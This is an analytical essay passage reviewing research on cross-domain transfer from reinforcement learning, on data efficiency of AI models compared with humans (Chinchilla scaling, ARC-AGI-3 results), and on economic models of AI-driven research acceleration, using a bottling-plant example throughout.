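Cheng and colleagues collected tasks in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means working out what a program does without running it. They trained separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, each on 3,000 tasks from a single field, and tested every copy on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training tasks came from another field. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the copy had been trained on that field. Results were similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, although the larger one also improved slightly on tables after training in other fields.

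Their explanation is that Qwen's original training data already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that further training of almost any kind helped it use that material. This is a hypothesis, because they did not count the documents on each field in that data. Comparing the models over many attempts gives it some support. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the original 7-billion-weight model caught up with the further-trained one when both had 64 attempts at each problem, so the further training had mainly made occasional successes more frequent. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver deduces who lives in which house, models further trained on logic solved puzzles that the original models did not. The larger model's results fit the explanation less well, because its further-trained version stayed ahead on AIME however many attempts the researchers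 allowed.

If this is right, transfer depends on what the model has already learned about the target field. Cheng and colleagues also found that practice in other fields helped much less on hard tests than on easy ones, even within mathematics and programming, which makes it less likely that transfer alone will produce experts.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that training on mathematics can improve other skills, but that this depends heavily on the training method. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics with RL, and another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Both became much better at mathematics. The RL copy also improved at programming, from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, and slightly at medical questions, from 37.6% to 40.2% on HeadQA. The imitating copy fell to 21.9% and 34.8%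 on the same tests, and its score for following instructions dropped from 69.2% to 42.3%.

Huan and colleagues' transfer index is the average relative gain on other reasoning tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics tests. The RL copy's index is about 80%, but most of this comes from one planning test, ACPBench, on which the score rose from 10.7% before training to 65.4% after it. The first score may have been low because the untrained model gave answers in the wrong form. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15%.

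Li and colleagues' results show that the format of a model's answers can distort measurements of transfer between fields. Mathematics practice raised a base Qwen model's score on zebra puzzles from 0.27% to 21.46%, and programming practice raised it to 31.24%. But the "instruct" version of the same model, which Alibaba had already taught to follow instructions, scored 31.50% with no extra practice and slipped to 29.66% after the mathematics. The base model had probably learned to lay out its answers properly, not to solve puzzles. Answer format can also make practice look harmful. Practice at Countdown, an arithmetic game, cut the base model's average in programming from 67.46% to 29.59%, but the instruct version's only from 72.87% to 70.54%.

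*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the claim that a model must practise in a field to improve in it. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, with its replies scored by a second model trained on human preferences. Its mathematics improved almost as much as if it had practised mathematics. Another copy, trained only on mathematics, raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Yin and colleagues checked the mathematics answers for problems of form and found that the gains came mostly from better reasoning.

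Yet mathematics and programming are the fields that Cheng and colleagues found benefit from practice elsewhere. Open-ended conversation benefited less. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat replies, mathematics practice raised the score from 4.3% to 29.9%, while chat practice raised it to 61.2%. Scoring the mathematics-trained copy with the preference model instead of an exact checker added only 4.4 points, so the difference came largely from what the model practised on. Negotiating with investors is much more like these conversations than like solving a competition problem.

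### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

Running a bottling line takes a long series of actions, so experiments in which models act step by step and see the results are more relevant than exam questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five environments: a shopping website, questions that require a search engine, a crafting game, household chores in a simulated home, and a simple grid world. They trained Qwen2.5 models in one environment and tested them in the other four. On average, the 3-billion-parameter model gained about 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 points in the others. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 41 and 3.4 points.

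Training on easy tasks carried over well to hard tasks in the same environment. When the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose by 60.1 points, but this training helped little in the simulated home.

A transfer ratio makes such results easier to compare. It is the gain from training in other fields divided by the gain from training in the tested field, so 100% means training in other fields helped just as much.

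| Practised on | Tested on | Score before | After this practice | After practice in the tested field | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Mathematics (Yin and colleagues) | 71.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 93% |
| Mathematics | Chat (Yin and colleagues) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Search questions | Shopping (Xi and colleagues) | 28.6 | 47.1 | 86.5 | 32% |
| Mathematics | Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers (Li and colleagues) | 17.9 | 26.7 | 94.3 | 12% |
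| Grid world | Shopping (Xi and colleagues) | 28.6 | 10.3 | 86.5 | −32% |

The ratios are rough because the researchers did not always use the same amount of computing power for both kinds of practice. The negative ratio is not an isolated result, though, since *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which agents got worse in unseen environments as they got better in the ones where they practised.

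All these models are small. Dwarkesh estimates that frontier models have roughly five trillion weights, about seven hundred times as many as the larger of Xi and colleagues' two models. Transfer might improve with size, and the results from bigger models are somewhat better.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks in the simulated customer support department of a computer parts shop. Its pass rate on other tasks from the same shop rose 11.4 percentage points, from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also gained 4.5, 6.8 and 7.4 points on three outside tests of how well models use software tools, which is a lot of transfer relative to the gain on the shop's own tasks. But the 7.4-point gain was on a test of retail customer service, which is nearly the same job, and the 6.8-point gain amounts to about seven tasks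 on a test of 108. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI companies.

DeepSeek trained its model on a far more varied set of over 85,000 agent tasks, including 4,417 in 1,827 synthetic environments that an AI system had built. In one, the model plans a three-day trip that must meet many conditions on hotels, restaurants and prices. The trained model did well on several tests whose tools and environments it had not met in RL. On MCP-Universe, for example, it scored 45.9%, compared with 50.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek also found that RL on the synthetic tasks alone raised scores on such tests, whereas RL on programming and search alone did not. In an intelligence explosion, the company would train its AI on programming more than anything else. This evidence suggests it would need to add a wide range of other tasks, though AI systems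 could apparently build many of them.

The benefit to other fields also depends on which field the AI trains in. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which reports changes in a guaranteed minimum accuracy rather than in accuracy itself, found that mathematics was the best source. Training in mathematics raised that minimum by up to 25.9 points in general reasoning, while training in SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered it by 4.0 points in mathematics. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer varied sharply with the source, and it proposes that developers estimate during training which fields help the others and train more on those. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would have good reason to do this, and would already be training it on plenty of mathematics.

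### What the companies' purchases suggest

AI companies keep most of their experiments on transfer private, but some of what they buy is visible. Dwarkesh points to data suppliers' job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write securities filings, and dozens of other specialists. By his account, each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, and the industry that supplies them earns billions of dollars a year. Reed cites a description by Mechanize, which builds RL environments, in which an engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. If practice in one field carried over well to others, the companies would not need to buy skills one at a time.

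Reed adds that companies have used RL heavily for well over a year and would have shown off broad transfer by now if they had it. He notes that Dwarkesh repeatedly pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on this point. According to Reed, Amodei offered only analogies with GPT-2, an early language model that generalised from predicting a wide range of text.

The purchases are some evidence that transfer is weak, but not strong evidence. Suppose that transfer makes a model 80% reliable at an accounting task and that customers will pay only for 95%. The company will buy accounting data to close the gap, even though most of the model's reliability came from transfer. Dwarkesh himself observes that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. If a skill costs $20 million to add and customers use it in a billion sessions, the cost is two cents a session. A company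 with rivals would be unlikely to wait for better transfer to save that much. Good transfer would even make data more valuable, since each purchase would improve several fields.

The change in cost from one field to the next would be much more informative than the total cost. If training on one skill helps a lot with others, the tenth office skill a company adds should need far less data than the first. Neither Dwarkesh nor Reed gives such figures.

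General skills, such as staying coherent over long tasks, might transfer while knowledge of particular fields does not. Davidson separates the two in the Forethought essay, but he thinks generalisation from RL is still fairly limited.

In one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, using a search tool that returned at most ten results. It received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and treated the list as complete. The habit of checking whether a full page of results is missing some would help in almost any office, but knowing the shop's refund policy would be useless anywhere else. Companies may be paying for that kind of local knowledge in field after field, while general habits carry over without separate training.

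Xi and colleagues found that transfer depended on how far the new environment differed from the training environment in background knowledge, in what the agent could see and in what it could do. An AI that had practised mostly on AI research might therefore start at the plant as an unusually careful novice. It would read the whole fault log and change one setting at a time, but it wouldn't know which of the filling machine's warnings the operators ignore.

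### Running a transfer test

Researchers who want to know whether practice at AI research would help an AI work on a bottling line should exclude that whole field from training, not just some of its tasks. If Xi and colleagues had tested only on unseen shopping tasks, the results would have suggested excellent generalisation, but tests in other environments showed how narrow the learning was. Researchers should also decide when to stop training without looking at the held-out scores. Cheng and colleagues chose the version of each model with the best average on the tests they reported, which probably inflated their results a little.

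Another danger is that tasks from the target field leak into the training set. Cheng and colleagues dropped 27.2% of their mathematics tasks because the question appeared word for word inside another one. This rule misses reworded questions, so somebody still has to read a sample of the training tasks to look for disguised ones from the target field.

Researchers also need to compare the trained model with two other copies. One should be trained directly in the target field with the same computing power, since a gain of five points means little if direct training would have brought fifty. The other should be trained in the source field but with random rewards. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which random or wrong rewards improved Qwen's mathematics, an effect that was much weaker in other families of models. The Cheng, Huan, Li, Xi and Yin studies all relied mainly on Qwen, so some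 of the apparent transfer might have appeared after almost any training.

Suppose researchers test a model on 200 faults in a simulated bottling line, and it repairs 20% of them before training. They then train three copies of the model, using 1,000 hours of computing for each. The first copy practises debugging programs and then repairs 26% of the faults. The second practises on the simulated line, with different faults, and repairs 60%. The third practises debugging but is scored at random, and it repairs 23%, perhaps because it has learned to set out its answers properly. Debugging skill added 26 − 23 = 3 points and practice on the line added 60 − 23 = 37, which gives a transfer ratio of 3/37, or about 8%. Without the third copy, the researchers would have calculated 6/40, or 15%.

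Even the 3 points may be due to chance, because with 200 faults the standard error of the difference between two copies' scores is about 4 points. Reducing it to 1.5 would take around 1,600 faults. The researchers should also repeat the training, because two runs on the same tasks can give different results.

Even if the ratio is low on the first day, the debugging practice might help the copy learn the line faster than a fresh one. The researchers could test this by letting the debugging copy practise there too. If it reached 60% after 600 hours, instead of the fresh copy's 1,000, its earlier training would have reduced the practice needed by 40% while barely changing its first score.

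## How much data people and models need to learn a skill

How long an AI would stay a novice on the bottling line depends on its sample efficiency, and the obvious comparison is with people. Today's models seem to need thousands or even millions of times more data than people do, but the gap depends heavily on what one counts.

### Counting the words and the hours

Dwarkesh estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour and 200 million by adulthood, which is consistent with eighteen years of sixteen waking hours a day. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, which is near the top of his range and would take 200 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million words.

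His other main example is driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours. He thinks the teenager needs at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed, even counting the sixteen years of life before the first lesson. Sixteen years is about 93,000 waking hours, so by his estimate the companies would need 93 million to 930 million hours of driving. Tesla's customers have driven roughly ten billion miles with its supervised system, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, within that range. Waymo's cars have driven around 200 million miles without a human driver. At 25 miles an hour, that is only about 90 times the teenager's waking hours, although Waymo also trains in simulation.

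| What one counts | Person | AI | AI's amount divided by the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 200 million by adulthood | 10–200 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 1 million |
| Words and sensory data | 10–100 billion tokens | 10–200 trillion tokens | 100 to 20,000 |
| Driving practice only | 20 hours | 330 million hours (Tesla) | About 17 million |
| Driving practice and all earlier life | 93,000 hours | 330 million hours (Tesla) | About 3,500 |

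The driving figures probably exaggerate the gap, because they count all the miles the companies have collected rather than the minimum they needed. The companies also want a car that is safer than an ordinary driver, whereas 20 hours of practice produces a beginner. A fair comparison would measure how much practice people and models each need to reach the same level of skill.

### Evolution, the senses and curiosity

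Some people object that a newborn doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts from random weights. Dwarkesh replies that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. It takes up about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins. He thinks evolution more likely supplied the settings of the learning process and the goals that steer it, and that the brain still does its equivalent of training within a lifetime.

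This reply rules out an inherited store of knowledge as large as a model's weights, but a small inheritance could still matter a lot. An inborn tendency to treat the world as solid objects that still exist when hidden would take up little space and save a child much learning. If so, evolution explains part of the gap, and whatever makes people learn so quickly may be compact enough for researchers to find.

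Evolution doesn't so easily explain why models need more teaching than people do to learn later skills. Dwarkesh points out that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, yet companies hire hundreds of experts to add one skill to a model that has already finished its main training. This comparison is closer to the bottling line example than the comparison about words is, because the apprentice and the AI would both start work on the line with their general education complete.

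Another objection is that people learn from far more than words. Dwarkesh estimates that all sensory data up to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which still leaves a large gap. Other ways of counting remove the gap. On a common estimate, the eyes send the brain about ten million bits a second, or about 250 terabytes over twelve years of waking hours. That is three times the disk space of 40 trillion tokens of text. Most of this visual data repeats what the eyes sent a moment earlier, and nobody knows how much to subtract.

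Dwarkesh answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the amount of sensory data people receive can't be what makes them clever. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a more qualified argument, that deaf or blind people do much worse on language tasks but can often reason normally about new problems. This is good evidence that no particular sense is essential, but weaker evidence that the total amount of sensory data doesn't matter, since a blind child still hears, touches and moves through the world all day. An apprentice at the plant has also spent years watching things tip over and get stuck, which is useful around a filling machine even if it adds nothing to general intelligence.

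Children can also choose what to explore and ask about, whereas a model in its main training reads whatever its developers supply. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples well can improve exponentially faster. According to the same essay, this could explain the entire gap, but that is doubtful because the things children choose to look at don't seem especially informative.

### Why a larger model would not close the gap

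The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is about twenty times as large as a frontier model, which Dwarkesh guesses has five trillion weights. Larger models learn more from the same text, so people might need less data than models simply because their brains are larger.

A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 can test this idea. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text, and named the formula's best-known product Chinchilla. It predicts a model's loss, L, which measures how badly the model predicts new text:

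L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict every word. The other published constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The computing power that training takes is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade weights against text. Raising N by 1% lowers the weights term, A/N^α, by about α per cent. Lowering D by 1% to pay for it raises the text term, B/D^β, by about β per cent. At the best split the two effects cancel:

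α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The weights term is therefore β/α, or 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82, times the text term, and the two together come to 1.82 text terms. With infinitely many weights, the weights term would vanish, and the text term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without making the loss any worse. Since the text term varies as 1/D^0.28, the developer could cut the text by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

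This is where Dwarkesh gets his claim that giving a model infinitely many parameters would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about ten. Making the model twenty times larger, roughly the size of the brain, would reduce the text it needs by a factor of only about 4.5.

Dwarkesh adds that other constants would give a similar result, and he is largely right. A and B drop out, which leaves a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). If the two exponents are equal, the factor is about 7 when they are 0.35 and 32 when they are 0.2. It would reach a thousand only if they were as low as 0.1.

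The assumption that the developer split the budget optimally matters more. Many companies train smaller models on far more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per weight, compared with the recommended 20. For a model with 10 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives a weights term of 0.16 and a text term of 0.08, so infinite weights would cut the text needed by a factor of about 56. A network that runs on a car's own computer must also be small, so some of the gap in driving may reflect the computer's limits rather than the learning algorithm. But even a factor of 56 is far below the ratios in the table.

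The formula has other limits. It predicts loss on text, and people are poor at guessing the next word, so a model might match a person's skills without reaching any particular loss. A slightly lower loss might also make a model much better at learning new tasks from a few examples. The formula also assumes that a model sees each token about once and learns by the usual method, and it leaves out everything after the main training.

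### Training on a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues studied the first two of those omissions by asking how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens from the web, which is about the number of words in Dwarkesh's childhood example.

The usual approach, training a larger model and showing it the text several times, soon stopped helping. After too many repetitions, the models fitted the training text too closely and their loss on new text rose. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss with this approach was 3.75.

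The researchers then increased weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about thirty times the standard one. With it, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and extrapolating the trend to an infinitely large model gave a loss of 3.43. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating both the size and the number of models to infinity gave a loss of 3.17, which the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match. These limits lie far beyond anything the researchers trained, but their best real ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, did as well as the usual approach would with 3.75 times as much text.

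A single small model can keep most of these gains. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A small model even outperformed a teacher of its own size. The synthetic text contained no new information about the world, so the student must have learned more from the original text.

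Nevertheless, the experiments support Dwarkesh's suspicion that people are on a different curve from models. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens. As the text increased, loss fell at nearly the same rate for each method, so better training multiplied the value of the text by a roughly constant amount. With their fitted exponents of about 0.235, halving the gap between a model's loss and the lowest it could reach still takes about nineteen times as much text. Even multiplying the 5.17-fold gain by the 8.5-fold gain from infinite weights, which double-counts some of the improvement, gives only a factor of 44.

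Their last experiment is closer to learning a trade, because the model had already finished its general training. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a set of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the whole set averaged 39.2%, so the researchers claim a 17.5-fold saving in data. That probably overstates the saving. About half of the ensemble's improvement over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repetition, and the researchers did not similarly tune the training of the model that used all 73 billion.

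Still, the result suggests that models need so much data partly because developers had little reason to make training more data-efficient while they could always add more web text. That is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for this training grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%.

### Whether models are getting better at learning from data

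Dwarkesh doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks companies have mostly widened and improved the data instead. He cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can train on answers collected through a model's public interface, but it can't copy training tricks this way, so the short lag suggests that data matter more than tricks. This inference is weak because tricks also spread when researchers publish or change employers.

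Measures of algorithmic progress don't contradict him, because they track computing rather than sample efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. On one simple measure, the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The averaging method in Kim and colleagues' experiments needs less text but uses much more computing power, so it could count as progress in sample efficiency and a step backwards in algorithmic efficiency.

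Researchers disagree about how far past progress has reduced the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", which would mean that a lack of data won't limit AI progress. An improvement is data-augmenting if it has the same effect as multiplying the amount of text, D, by some number m, so the text term in the Chinchilla formula becomes B/(mD)^β. If m is 10, a model learns from one trillion tokens what an older one learned from ten trillion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Millidge (2025) among those who think a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back, and Gundlach and colleagues for the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training will be the limit instead.

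Better text also raises m, so estimating m does not settle the matter. If a company removes spam from its training set and adds worked solutions, its model learns more from each token even though the learning algorithm is the same. Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress may therefore be progress in data, as Epoch AI has suggested.

Researchers could separate the effects of better methods and better text by training models with each combination of old or new method and old or new text. Suppose that reaching a certain score takes 1,000 billion tokens with the old method and old text, 500 billion with the new method and old text, 100 billion with the old method and new text, and 50 billion with the new method and new text. The need for text has fallen twentyfold, by a factor of two from the better method and ten from the better text. Only the factor of two would be likely to help at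 the bottling plant, because nobody has improved the line's records.

Forecasters would overstate the AI's learning speed tenfold if they applied the whole twentyfold gain to a new trade. They could also understate it by dividing a model's entire training set among its skills, because most of that text was not needed for learning the new trade.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

A new worker at the plant has already learned a lot while growing up, so it is fairer to give an adult and a trained model the same unfamiliar task and count how much experience each needs to learn it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to do roughly this.

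In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls, rules or aim. The games use no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means some people solved each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

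The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. For each level, *Schema* (2026) gives it as

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the AI's number of actions and h is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets 6%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15, so an AI that finishes three levels with twice the human number of actions gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%. Squaring the ratio makes progress look faster than it is, because an AI that halves its actions can quadruple its score.

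Scores rose quickly in 2026. When the foundation released the benchmark in March, the best frontier model scored 0.5% on the private games. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two results come from different harnesses, the programs that show the model each frame, carry out its moves and control what it can remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarised the history when it grew too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports for comparing Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard one. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rose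 from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

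François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had already rejected poor harnesses as an excuse for low scores. The Decoder reports that he argued a general intelligence should manage a new task without special preparation, because ordinary people do. His argument works well against a harness that contains hints about the games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The argument is much weaker against a harness that only preserves the model's own thoughts, since human players also remember their recent thoughts. An AI working in a bottling plant would have such a memory, so Astra's higher score better indicates what it could do there.

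With that memory and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. But Astra needed a great deal of computing power. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

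The model might have done so well because it had trained on similar games. A developer can use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles with checkable answers and then train on them. ARC Prize believes that something like this spoiled its two earlier benchmarks. While solving one of the older puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours, although the testers had not mentioned the numbering or the benchmark. According to ARC Prize (2026), the new private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, and one contestant found that results on the public games predicted the official ranking poorly. But a company could still generate thousands of games of its own, and ARC Prize doesn't report whether OpenAI did.

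Practice can't explain all of the rise. Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed only its memory, and Sol had the same practice both times. But practice could explain much of the jump from Sol to Astra. Preparation aimed at these games clearly helps, because *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a system that scored 16.53% on the hidden competition games with a single graphics chip and no internet connection. The people who tested the games had presumably played video games before, so they had practice too. Practice would matter for the bottling line if it had taught Astra to solve this kind of puzzle without making it faster at learning anything else.

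Dwarkesh published his essay before Astra's release. His training figures still hold, because Astra also needed an enormous amount of data before it played its first game. But the result weakens his claim that an educated model needs far more data than an educated person to learn each new skill, at least for skills that take a few minutes to learn. The median human attempt at one of these games lasted 7.4 minutes.

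ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. On a bottling line, the same kind of jam can have different causes, and a bad adjustment may not cause trouble until the next shift. A game's whole history can fit in Astra's memory, with some summarising, but three months of fault logs and camera footage would not. The AI would have to decide what to keep before it knew which details mattered, or change its weights and again face the problem of sample efficiency in training.

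## Whether AI research could speed up while other skills lag

An AI company could put off the problem of learning from scarce data for a while, because its systems can speed up AI research without expertise in fields where data are scarce, such as bottling. Cunningham and colleagues model how this could happen mathematically, separating "narrow" capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. They admit that the real division would be less clean. A narrow acceleration would plausibly include other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming, and might later spread to work that is harder to check.

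### When improvement sustains itself

The model relies on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If y = x², for example, the elasticity of y with respect to x is 2.

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. A affects the speed of its own improvement directly, because past discoveries can make the next ones harder or easier to find. It also has an effect through AI systems, since better algorithms produce more capable AI researchers, who then find improvements faster. To get the strength of this loop through AI systems, one multiplies the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates without any more chips or human researchers if

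direct effect + (effect of A on narrow capability × effect of narrow capability on the speed of improvement) > 1

Suppose the three elasticities are 0.4, 0.9 and 1, which gives a total of 1.3. Doubling A then multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^1.3, or about 2.5. Since A has only doubled, its percentage growth rate is about 23% higher. With a total of 0.8, the speed would rise only 1.7-fold and the percentage growth rate would fall by 13%.

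Broad capability does not appear in this condition at all. Its growth rate is the growth rate of A multiplied by a "passthrough", the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in A. The passthrough can itself change as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "superelasticity" for the percentage change in the passthrough when A rises by 1%, and broad capability accelerates only if

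the total above + superelasticity > 1

If the total is 1.3 and the superelasticity is −0.5, the sum is 0.8. Algorithms then improve at a rising rate while the growth of broad capability slows. Cunningham and colleagues think the superelasticity could be negative if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but a lack of data holds it back in other practical work.

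### A worked example with data

Cunningham and colleagues leave data out of this part of their model. The example below adds data, using an illustrative formula and invented numbers that are not theirs. (They do use a formula of the same shape elsewhere, for two computing processes whose costs add up.)

narrow skill = A

broad skill = A × D / (A + D)

A is the quality of the algorithm, and D is the amount of usable data about a field such as bottling, measured in units comparable with A. Broad skill can never exceed the smaller of the two, so it stays low if the algorithm is poor or data are scarce. Even if A rises from 1 to 10,000, broad skill cannot exceed D.

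| Data about the field | Broad skill when A = 1 | Broad skill when A = 10,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| D stays at 10 | 0.91 | 9.99 | 11-fold |
| D starts at 10 and grows as A^0.5 | 0.91 | 909 | 1,000-fold |
| D is 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

In the top row, better algorithms save computing power but not data, which Dwarkesh suspects describes recent progress fairly well. Narrow skill rises 10,000-fold, but broad skill rises only 11-fold. Broad skill has already reached 9.1 when A is 100, and the remaining hundredfold improvement in algorithms adds less than one unit.

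The middle row is close to Davidson's position. It assumes that no new data are collected but that better algorithms get more out of the existing data, so the effective amount grows. Broad skill still ends up well behind narrow skill, at 909 against 10,000. But if algorithms are accelerating by a comfortable margin, broad skill accelerates too, because its passthrough levels off at about 0.5 instead of falling to zero. Nobody has measured this exponent, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.5, broad skill would rise only about 28-fold.

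The bottom row is Reed's position on most work outside programming, where he sees no data for better sample efficiency to act on. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on D being exactly zero. If D starts at 0.01 and grows as A^0.5, broad skill rises about a hundredfold, although only to 1. The formula also leaves out transfer, so it assigns no skill to a system with no bottling data, even though a novice who has read the manual and understands pumps can do something. Reed's argument is therefore stronger as a claim that D is very small, but then the result also depends on how much skill algorithms can get from the little data there is.

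### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI research is close to a self-sustaining acceleration. For this they go back to a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, and that research effort, which combines staff and computing power, has been tripling too. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7.1 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself with no more staff or chips, those 7.1 points must make AI systems useful enough to triple research effort again. Spread evenly over the points, with ln for the natural logarithm, this requires

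ln 3 / 7.1 ≈ 0.15

or about 15% more research effort per point.

Recent gains fall short of this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in their productivity, which works out to ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

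The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9% gain per point is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent gain would be ln 2 / 4, or 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

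The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and even the 9% average would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list skills specific to AI R&D among the reasons an acceleration might fade. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, however, and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

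The calibration is even less informative about breadth. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is close to zero because the index has risen steadily each time training compute has multiplied. But the index is built from benchmarks, and bottling has none, so the index could keep rising steadily even if the passthrough to bottling fell towards zero.

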